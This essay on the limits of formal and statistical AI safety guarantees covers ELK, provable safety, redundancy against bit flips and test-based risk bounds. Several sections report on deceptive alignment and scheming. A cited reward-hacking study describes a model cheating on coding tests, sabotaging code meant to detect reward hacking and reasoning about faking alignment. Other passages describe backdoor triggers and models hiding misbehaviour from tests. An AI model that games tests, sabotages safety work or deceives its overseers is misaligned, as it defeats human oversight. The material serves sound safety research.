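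Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The two SmartVault reporters illustrate the problem, since feedback on answers can't distinguish reporters that give the same answers. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use what happens inside the network, or methods that accept less than certainty.

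*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under overseers of varying quality and telling it how good each one is, in the hope that it will later behave as it would for an ideal overseer. This might well work, but it isn't certain to, because it depends on the model generalizing as intended, and the breaker would deny that it will.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its plan to look inside the network. ARC would detect structure in the weights as it forms during training, use that structure to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests with ordinary inputs from 2026 would never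 reveal the change in behavior, but an analysis of the weights might.

ARC's results so far are modest. A critique, *ARC's research agenda* (2026), identifies one concrete achievement, a method for estimating the average output of a simple network with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Trained networks are the harder and more important case. Christiano, in *Returning to ARC* (2026), gives the organisation about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

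### What limits on computation buy

Cryptography shows most clearly how much a guarantee can gain from physical limits, because some of its guarantees need them and others don't.

A one-time pad is secure even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The sender combines each bit of the message with a bit of a random key, flipping the message bit if the key bit is 1. For example, the message 1011 and the key 0110 give 1101. An opponent who intercepts 1101 can try all 16 possible keys, but they yield all 16 possible messages, once each. Because the key is random, the opponent learns nothing from the interception about which message is more likely. The key must be secret and as long as everything the sender will ever encrypt, since it is unsafe to use any part of it twice.

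Most encryption therefore uses short keys, often of 256 bits. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. An opponent with unlimited computing power could try them all and stop at the one that turns the intercepted text into readable English. So these ciphers are not secure against every logically possible opponent.

Physics makes that search very expensive. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at an absolute temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of empty space, that is about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. If the computer erases just one bit for each key, trying every key takes

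1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.6 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules.

The sun gives off about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so it would have to shine for 2.5 × 10²⁰ years, but it will last only about 10¹⁰ years.

This doesn't strictly show that the search is physically impossible. About 25 billion sun-like stars would give off enough energy over their lifetimes, and our galaxy has more stars than that. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid Landauer's limit. A quantum computer using Grover's algorithm would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps, though at a billion steps a second this would still take around 10²² years. So for the guarantee to hold, T must include the laws of physics and the premise that no opponent has a galaxy's worth of energy or that much time. This premise is about opponents' circumstances, so it isn't a law of physics, though few premises are safer.

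The cipher is also secure only if there is no shortcut, meaning a way to find the key without trying a large share of the possibilities. Cryptographers have looked hard for one without success, but they haven't proved that none exists. (A general proof that short-key ciphers resist every efficient attack would also settle P versus NP.) If a feasible shortcut exists, an opponent who uses it is physically possible, even if nobody has discovered the shortcut yet. Trust in the cipher therefore depends on what people know as well as on physics.

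Limits on computation also weaken auditors. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond how its outputs depend on its inputs. An auditor with unlimited computing power could still run the program on every input, but a real auditor could not find a rare dangerous behaviour in weights obfuscated this way. The Alignment Research Center gives this as its reason for watching the training process instead of relying on the finished weights.

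### Machines that can't break the rules

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose making dangerous AI behaviour physically impossible. Powerful hardware would only run programs that come with a formal proof that they meet a specification. A graphics processor would check the proof before running anything, and a DNA synthesizer would check it before making a sequence. They compare the resulting limits on software to "immutable laws of physics", since a program could no more break them than build a perpetual motion machine.

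The proposal relies on the fact that checking a proof is quick, even though finding one can mean searching an exponentially large space. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. People would therefore only have to trust the specification, the checker and the hardware, even if an AI system with unknown goals wrote both the program and the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated in some way, and that a capable AI may find that way. This is correct for a completely described computer, though the only proof may be far too long to write down. The argument is even weaker for claims about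 the outside world, because a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave out a fact that prevents the failure.

The Guaranteed Safe AI program of Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, is broader and also accepts bounds on the probability of harm. Its Level 4 world models come closest to covering everything physics allows. Such a model must be a sound abstraction, which roughly means that it allows everything the real system can do. For example, if a tank's valve takes between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds to close, the model can allow any time from 0 to 1 second. A proof that the tank never overflows in the model then covers the real valve.

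*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that any such proof would lapse when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues would address this by requiring in the specification that the system never enter conditions in which today's theories might be inaccurate. That seems adequate for most machines, since a new theory of quantum gravity, for example, is unlikely to change how a valve closes.

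### The model and the world

Andrew Dickson's more basic objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is that proofs are about symbols, so they can only show how a model of the world behaves, not how the world does. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to prove properties of its software. The proofs didn't cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent.

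Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. In 2022 researchers simulated a very simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. Dickson argues that predicting from physics alone what a new virus does to people would require simulating some 36 trillion human cells for years. It would also require knowing the body's initial state. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of a whole brain at the same resolution would take up over a billion terabytes.

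Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, just as they can write verifiable programs despite Rice's theorem. He added that the fundamental laws of physics are known for all ordinary conditions. The Standard Model and general relativity cover energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts.

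Another commenter replied that people can know the laws without being able to derive what follows from them. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, and they often choose them by experiment. Someone who knew only quantum field theory would have little hope of predicting the forms that ice takes under pressure. This is a strong point against Level 4 for complex systems. Restricting W to what physics allows only helps if somebody can work out what that includes, and nobody can do that for a human body.

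Dickson's objection has less force against narrow guarantees. A critic of the post pointed out that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain listed pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating a body. They also suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. In general, it looks much easier to prove that a system is protected from outside interference than that it will do no harm to anything outside it. Another commenter noted that a programmer can prove that a program resists a large class of attacks, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server elsewhere on the internet, because the proof would have to include every such server.

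AI has made proofs much easier to obtain since this exchange. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI systems have since solved open research problems with computer-checked proofs. The specification and the world model are now the harder parts. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their environment, build a simpler symbolic model for a verifier to analyse, and correct both when their predictions fail. Researchers can already measure the error of some of these simplified models, but an error measured on past data doesn't bound the error in every physically possible situation. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) likewise warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't make a world model safe, because errors in sensing, memory or feedback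 can still lead to unsafe decisions.

### Hardware faults

Even with a perfect world model, the short circuit would remain a problem. Physical computers sometimes fail at random, for example when a particle from space strikes a memory cell and flips a bit. The pump program from the last section provably never commands more than 10 litres a minute, but the proof covers only the program, not the computer running it. In the standard 64-bit format for numbers, flipping one particular bit turns 10 into 160. If this happens just after the last line has run, the pump receives a command for 160 litres a minute, even though the program and its proof are correct.

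The usual protection is redundancy. Suppose three computers calculate each command and a voting circuit passes on the majority's answer. Let each computer get a command wrong with probability p = 10⁻⁶, independently of the others, and let the voting circuit be perfect for now. The vote can only go wrong if at least two computers do, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹².

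With five computers, at least three have to fail, and the probability falls to about 10p³ = 10⁻¹⁷.

These improvements matter in practice. A million pumps that each receive one command a second get about 3 × 10¹³ commands a year. With one computer per pump, around 30 million of those commands would be wrong. With three, about 95 would be wrong, and with five, there would be about one wrong command every 3,000 years. But no number of computers brings the probability of a wrong command to zero, because no law of physics prevents all of them from failing at once.

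The assumptions behind 3 × 10⁻¹² are also optimistic. The calculation holds only if the computers fail independently, as does a similar one by Dalrymple and colleagues for two redundant parts. If one fault in a hundred comes from a shared cause, such as a power surge that hits all three computers, they fail together with probability 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times the calculated figure. The voting circuit can fail as well. Tegmark and Omohundro cite John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. He found that redundancy can control errors inside a machine, but the result is never more reliable than the part that delivers the final output.

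A mistake in the program is the worst kind of shared cause, because it will affect all three computers every time. Proof can rule out such a mistake, and redundancy helps with random faults, which no proof about the program covers. A careful engineer would use both and would still be left with some probability of failure.

Deliberate attacks can exploit the same physics. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. Taken literally, this cannot be proved, because it is physically possible for every sensor to fail during an attack. They also call for methods that prove bounds on probabilities, a goal engineers could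 meet.

ARC's original rule has the same problem. If a training method must work in every physically possible case, however unlikely, then every method fails. After training, stray particles could flip exactly the bits that turn a direct translator into a human simulator. An opponent could guess a 256-bit cipher key on the first attempt, with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁷. The breaker in ARC's game never makes moves like these, so the players must already be excluding some cases as too improbable. ARC now makes this explicit by aiming for an acceptably small chance of catastrophe.

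A guarantee based on physical possibility therefore has to include probabilities. One way is to take random faults out of the case w and require that

for every w in W, the probability that L(w) > ε is at most η,

where η is a small number that somebody has to choose. This is worst-case over inputs, environments and opponents but average-case over faults, much as the bound for shuffled Quicksort is worst-case over lists and average-case over shuffles.

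Engineers can estimate the probability of a hardware error by counting how often bits flip in a given chip at a given altitude. For training, the programmer chooses the distribution of the random starting weights, but nobody can yet calculate the probability that weights drawn from it would lead to a human simulator. The laws of physics are little help with that calculation.

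## Covering only what the regularities of machine learning allow

Nobody can calculate from physics how likely training is to produce a human simulator, but researchers can train networks and see what they get. Some would therefore limit a guarantee to the models that a given training process can produce. W then leaves out any model that the regularities of learning rule out, even if physics allows it.

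The best argument for limiting guarantees to what the regularities of machine learning allow is that a model does harm only if somebody runs it, and nobody can run a model that training never produces. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and some of them presumably encode hostile agents. A developer arguably doesn't have to allow for those settings if training never produces them, just as a bridge engineer doesn't have to allow for steel whose atoms lie in a pattern that no furnace produces.

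The argument only works for models that come straight out of training, since an attacker who edits the weights can reach settings that training can't. It also doesn't narrow the set of possible environments, since no regularity of machine learning rules out the stranger's bomb that goes off when the pump stops.

### Laws that hold other things being equal

This boundary adds the regularities of learning to T, but the known candidates for such regularities have exceptions. So do most laws outside physics, such as the economists' rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Such laws hold only "other things being equal", which can make them empty. If every exception is taken to show that other things weren't equal, no evidence can count against the law. *When Other Things Aren't Equal* (Pietroski and Rey, 1995) proposes that whoever defends the law must explain each exception by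 a factor that also explains something else. For example, if people buy more umbrellas at a higher price because it is raining, the rain also explains the wet streets.

A lawlike regularity should also hold in cases that haven't come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the limit set by the speed of light with the claim that no emerald has ever decorated a royal crown. Even if true, the emerald claim would have been false if a few rulers had chosen different crowns.

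Suppose someone claims that networks trained only on photographs never play expert chess. If one does, and its photographs turn out to show thousands of annotated chess positions, the claim still holds, because the positions would also explain why the network can read chess notation. If nobody can find an interfering factor of this kind, the claim was wrong. A guarantee, however, requires someone to list the interfering factors before the system is deployed.

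Limiting a guarantee to what the regularities of machine learning allow is hard at present, because those regularities are poorly understood. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that researchers have precise power laws relating a model's loss to its size and training computation, but no account of the mechanism behind them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls roughly as computation to the power −0.05. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. Without an account of the mechanism, nobody knows which changes to the training method would alter the exponent.

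### Holding the training setup fixed

If T includes the whole training setup, this boundary may be the same as the physical one. Once the code, data, hardware and seed (the number used to generate the program's random choices) are fixed, physics allows exactly one network, barring hardware faults, so the regularities of machine learning cannot narrow the possibilities further.

Now let only the seed vary. A 64-bit seed has 2⁶⁴ values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the program can return at most that many networks. Physics and the setup have already excluded almost all of the 2 to the power 16 billion settings. (Real hardware adds some variation, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time and round differently.)

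If a regularity of learning excludes only networks that no seed produces, it follows from physics and the training setup, and it is useful because nobody can try every seed. If it also excludes networks that a few seeds produce, it isn't strictly true, and the most anyone can claim is that those networks are improbable.

For a single, fully specified setup, the regularities of learning don't seem to add a separate kind of possibility. They matter more for guarantees about many setups at once, such as every language model trained on human text by gradient descent. Physics allows such models to vary enormously, and a regularity that held for all of them would rule out much of that variety.

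### Which functions training favours

AISI says the underlying problem is that infinitely many functions fit any training set but disagree on other inputs, much as in the no-free-lunch theorem. Which of these functions a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the preferences introduced by its architecture, optimizer and other design choices.

One source of bias is that some functions correspond to far more weight settings than others. Take a single artificial neuron with one input x, which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1. The neuron can compute four functions, with these probabilities:

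| Function | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3/8 |
| Always 0 | 3/8 |
| Copy the input | 1/8 |
| Reverse the input | 1/8 |

The two functions that ignore the input are three times as likely as the two that use it. Suppose the training data then show that the output for x = 1 is 1, so only "always 1" and "copy the input" fit. Bayesian sampling, which keeps the random draws that fit and discards the rest, gives "always 1" with probability 3/4.

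*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2019) reports a much stronger bias. A network with seven binary inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In the experiments, the same simple functions appeared repeatedly.

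Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, so its bias could differ from that of random sampling. Chris Mingard and colleagues compared the two in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021). They trained small image and text classifiers many times, recorded how often each labelling of held-out test items came up, and estimated how often Bayesian sampling would have produced it. The two frequencies agreed well across many orders of magnitude. The choice of optimizer and its settings made a smaller difference.

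This is good evidence that training favours simple functions in small classifiers. It is weaker evidence about large language models, especially after reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour determines which data it sees next. AISI also notes that networks with identical architectures can learn qualitatively different solutions, such as memorizing their data or generalizing from it.

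And a bias towards one function doesn't exclude the others. In the example with one neuron, "copy the input" still has probability 1/4, so a worst-case guarantee over everything that training can yield must cover it.

### The dispute over counting arguments

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues described what they called deceptive alignment, in which a model with some goal of its own behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal, then stops behaving well once it is deployed. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses a counting argument that training is likely to produce such models. According to this argument, many different goals would give a model a reason to behave well during training, but only a few match what the developers intended, so a model that does well in training probably has one of the unintended goals.

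Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Almost all the functions that fit a training set of handwritten digits would get about 10 percent of 10,000 new images right, no better than guessing. Yet ordinary networks trained on those digits get over 99 percent right. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities as equally likely tells us nothing about training, and put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

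Hubinger answered that they should have counted weight settings or programs instead. That kind of counting favours simple functions and correctly predicts that networks generalize, but he thinks it still favours deception.

Whether the intended goal outweighs all the deceptive ones depends on how many more bits each deceptive goal takes to specify and how many such goals there are, and nobody knows either number. Suppose the intended goal takes 60 bits, each deceptive goal takes 80, and every extra bit halves a goal's weight. Each deceptive goal is then about a million times less likely than the intended one. If there are 2⁴⁰ deceptive goals, their total weight is about a million times that of the intended goal, but if there are only 2¹⁰, it is about a thousandth.

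Belrose and Pope seem to be right about the crude version of the argument, but their reply doesn't show that training favours good goals. A bias towards simple functions explains why networks read digits well, but "do what the overseers want" may not be simple in the relevant sense. Deceptive models would also stay in W even if training were unlikely to produce them. If each of 1,000 independent training runs had a 0.1 percent chance of producing a deceptive model, the chance of getting at least one would be 63 percent.

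Hubinger has since lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophic misalignment from pretraining alone, in which a model only learns to predict text. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he puts it at 1–5%, down from 5–10% two years before. He had argued that training on prediction should produce predictors rather than agents, and this has held as models have grown, though he says this could change. He worries more about extensive reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. At the start of 2024, he put the chance that such training would be catastrophic at 20–25%, and he thinks developers have barely begun it.

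### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training environments

One regularity a developer might hope for is that training on coding tasks changes little besides how a model codes. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a serious exception in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

The researchers started with a pretrained model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick is to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so the tests appear to pass. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing ones they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its scores got worse on every test of broader misalignment, although they had not trained it to do any of the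 things these tests measured.

When the researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When they simply asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its answers about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools.

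When a one-line change to the training instructions made cheating acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. A plausible explanation is that a model learns it is the kind of system that does bad things when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission.

The study can't show how often this happens in normal training, since the researchers chose vulnerable environments and supplied the tricks. But it does show how fragile a regularity of learning can be. Two training runs with the same tasks and the same cheating generalized very differently because of one sentence in the prompt. Prompt wording is therefore one of the "other things" that have to be equal, though few people would have listed it beforehand.

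### A break in the trend of pretraining loss

Capabilities provide a clearer numerical test of whether regularities last. A language model's perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions of the next piece of text are. A perplexity of 8 means that these predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss and argued that developers should use it to compare models and set shared safety standards.

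In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed that record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Suppose that, just before the break, a developer had shown that its safety measures would work until log-perplexity fell by another 0.05. It would have had about two years and three months to prepare better measures on the old trend, but less than four months on the new one.

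Part of the break may come from the measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

If the break is real, it has a fairly ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On this account, the flat period was as unusual as the steep one, and other things were not equal in either period.

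Earlier changes in capability trends support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. A fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, didn't speed up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) reports that OpenAI's capability trend became about twice as steep in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. This difference in timing is easier to explain by a new training method, which companies can adopt in different years, than by a law of learning.

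The break therefore doesn't refute the power laws of 2020, which describe what happens when one method gets more computation. A trend over calendar years also depends on companies' decisions, so it is closer to the claim about emeralds and crowns. The methods also change a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. These results may not carry over to large models, because many improvements that help a lot in large training runs help little or even do harm in small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

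The link from loss to dangerous abilities isn't fixed either. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing more text before they answer.

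### What becomes solvable

A dependable regularity removes some of the earlier obstacles. W no longer includes the coincidental hostile agent or the direct translator whose bits stray particles have flipped, as long as a separate argument covers hardware faults.

In the SmartVault case, the breaker now has to argue that training would produce a human simulator, not just describe one. Researchers can test this by training many reporters on tasks where they know the truth and seeing whether they get human simulators or direct translators. The builder could still lose, because the human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator, and a bias towards simple functions would then favour the wrong reporter.

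Covering only what the regularities of machine learning allow doesn't make it much easier to infer what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations are among the simplest that fit a person's behaviour, so a preference for short programs doesn't steer a learner away from them. A network's inductive bias isn't exactly a preference for short programs, and it might favour the sensible explanation, but someone would have to show that it does.

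### When a regularity breaks

If a regularity in T turns out to be false, the guarantee doesn't cover the actual world. A developer could prove that a harmful model is impossible given the regularities in T, and training could still produce it.

If the regularity failed, the proof would still be valid, so the developer could not detect the failure from the proof. A broken regularity can also affect many models at once. Suppose a company trains 1,000 models by a new method, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful because of a bad seed. The expected number of harmful models from bad seeds is 0.001. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the regularity fails under the new method and makes every model harmful, the expected number from that failure is 10, or 10,000 times as many. Most of the risk then comes from the chance that the regularity fails, which training with more seeds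 under the old method would not reduce.

Developers can reduce this risk by retesting whenever they change the method and tying the guarantee to conditions they can measure. A limit based on measured loss, like the one Pachocki proposes, would have taken effect earlier when the trend steepened, while one based on a forecast date would have come too late.

Retesting works less well if greater capability itself breaks the regularity. So far, misaligned models have been easy to catch, partly because they write their bad intentions down. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to expect this to change. A weak model can't convincingly play a superintelligent AI, so training rewards it for playing simpler characters, whose misbehaviour is often crude. As models improve, training may favour characters that are good at hiding what they want, which would make the tests less reliable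 when the developer most needed them.

Other conditions are hard to check in any model. Some proposals involve training AI systems to debate each other, with proofs that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium. As AISI notes, these proofs apply only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium, and whether learning theory can be used to detect this is still an open question.

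## Covering what a realistic prior makes likely enough

The stranger's bomb, which goes off when the pump stops, belongs to W under every definition so far. Most engineers would still leave it out because it is so unlikely. They can do that by using a realistic prior, which gives each case its probability on present evidence.

Safety teams have limited time, so working on one failure leaves less time for the others. Suppose the chance of the bomb is one in a trillion, the chance that a supplier has planted a backdoor trigger in the pump's controller is one in a thousand, and a team can halve either. If both would cause the same flood, halving the chance of the backdoor removes a billion times as much risk as halving the chance of the bomb. Some physically possible disasters, such as a thief guessing a bank's 256-bit key on the first attempt, are too unlikely to deserve any effort.

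Every real safety decision also accepts some risk. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites this target as a model of strict evidence. Hardly anyone wants to ground every aircraft, even though that would bring the rate to zero.

Navaie doesn't recommend a number for AI, because alignment lacks the accident records, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make aviation's number meaningful. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to supply the prior. People who can't agree on one could ask for a bound that holds under every prior in a set, known as a credal set. Even so, any developer who deploys a system accepts some level of risk, whether or not they state a number.

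### Three ways to use a prior

A guarantee can use a prior P to bound the expected loss:

E[L] ≤ ε.

It can instead bound the probability of a catastrophe, meaning a loss above some level c:

P(L > c) ≤ η.

Or it can ignore every case with a probability below a threshold θ and set a worst-case bound on the rest:

L(w) ≤ c for every w with P(w) ≥ θ.

These can give completely different results. Suppose loss is the number of deaths in a year. System A kills one person every year. System B has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, and System C has a one-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people. Otherwise, B and C do no harm.

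| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 expected death | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| At most a one-in-10-million chance of over 1,000 deaths | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| At most 1,000 deaths in any case with a probability of one in 100,000 or more | Pass | Pass | Pass |

System C has 80 expected deaths, but it passes the probability bound because that bound does not distinguish 1,001 deaths from eight billion. The threshold excludes the only cases in which B and C do any harm, so all three systems pass it.

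The expected loss and the probability of catastrophe do limit each other somewhat. If the expected number of deaths is at most 1, the chance of 1,000 or more deaths is at most one in 1,000, by Markov's inequality. Conversely, if the loss never exceeds M, a system that meets the probability bound has an expected loss of at most c + ηM, which is 1,000 + 800 = 1,800 deaths with the numbers in the table.

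Expected loss is a better guide than a probability bound to where effort does the most good. But it requires a number for how bad each outcome is, and if losses have no upper limit, a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. A probability bound only requires people to agree on what counts as a catastrophe, which makes it easier to write into a law or a safety policy. The Alignment Research Center's current aim is such a bound: an acceptably small chance of catastrophe.

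### Many unlikely cases can be likely together

Ignoring cases below a threshold is tempting because it gives engineers a finite list to work through. Suppose a developer thinks of 10,000 independent ways a model could cause a disaster this year, each with a probability of one in 10,000, and decides to ignore anything less likely than one in 1,000. The developer then ignores all of them. The chance that at least one happens is

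1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Whether a case meets the threshold also depends on how finely someone divides up the cases. "The model leaks its users' data this year" might have a probability of 1 percent. Splitting this case by the second the leak begins gives about 31.5 million cases, each with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. All of them fall below any threshold a developer is likely to choose, even though the model hasn't changed.

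Repetition has the same effect. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one query in a million. People now send language models billions of queries a day, so that rate would mean thousands of harmful answers a day.

The remedy is to limit the total probability of everything ignored. If the 10,000 disasters may have a total probability of at most one in 1,000, they can average at most one in ten million. US regulators set aviation's target this way. They allowed about one catastrophic accident from system failures per ten million flight hours, assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share. An AI developer would also have to reserve part of the total for failures nobody has thought of, and it is hard to say how much.

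### What a clean test record proves

Some of these probabilities can come from testing. Suppose a system fails on each run with the same probability p, independently of the other runs. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound U is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, so

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives U ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates from the exact formula that bounding the error rate at one in 1,000 takes 2,995 readings of critical fields without a mistake. Demonstrating aviation's target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flight by one aircraft.

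The probability that the failure rate is below U also depends on what the tester believed before the test, so it isn't the same as the 95 percent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean record should change those beliefs. Suppose a tester thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.5 percent. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. If the two candidate rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same record lowers it only to about 43 percent. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000 and the lower rate is half that, even 100,000 clean prompts wouldn't halve the odds of the higher rate.

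A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a longer test. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign, an organised attempt to provoke harmful behaviour, that would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from the benchmark with rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent. But someone has to know both success rates, because if a campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous and acceptable models alike, its failure provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

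The bound of 3/n is easy to misuse because n must count independent runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI companies. One from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, and in a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counted as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Suppose a model fails none of 3,000 runs, made up of 30 attempts at each of 100 tasks. If the runs are independent, its failure rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. If all attempts at the same task turn out the same way, n is effectively 100 and the bound is 3 percent.

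Trying each request only once can also mislead. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained chat models 313 harmful requests. When they always took the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Testers therefore learn little from a clean record about requests that users phrase differently.

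### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Such changes between testing and use are the main reason to care about failures that are too rare to see in tests. Suppose no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing. Then, for any set of bad inputs,

P(bad input in use) ≤ k × P(bad input in testing).

If k is a million and the developer can tolerate a probability of one in 1,000 in use, the probability in testing must be at most one in a billion. Random testing would take three billion clean runs to show that.

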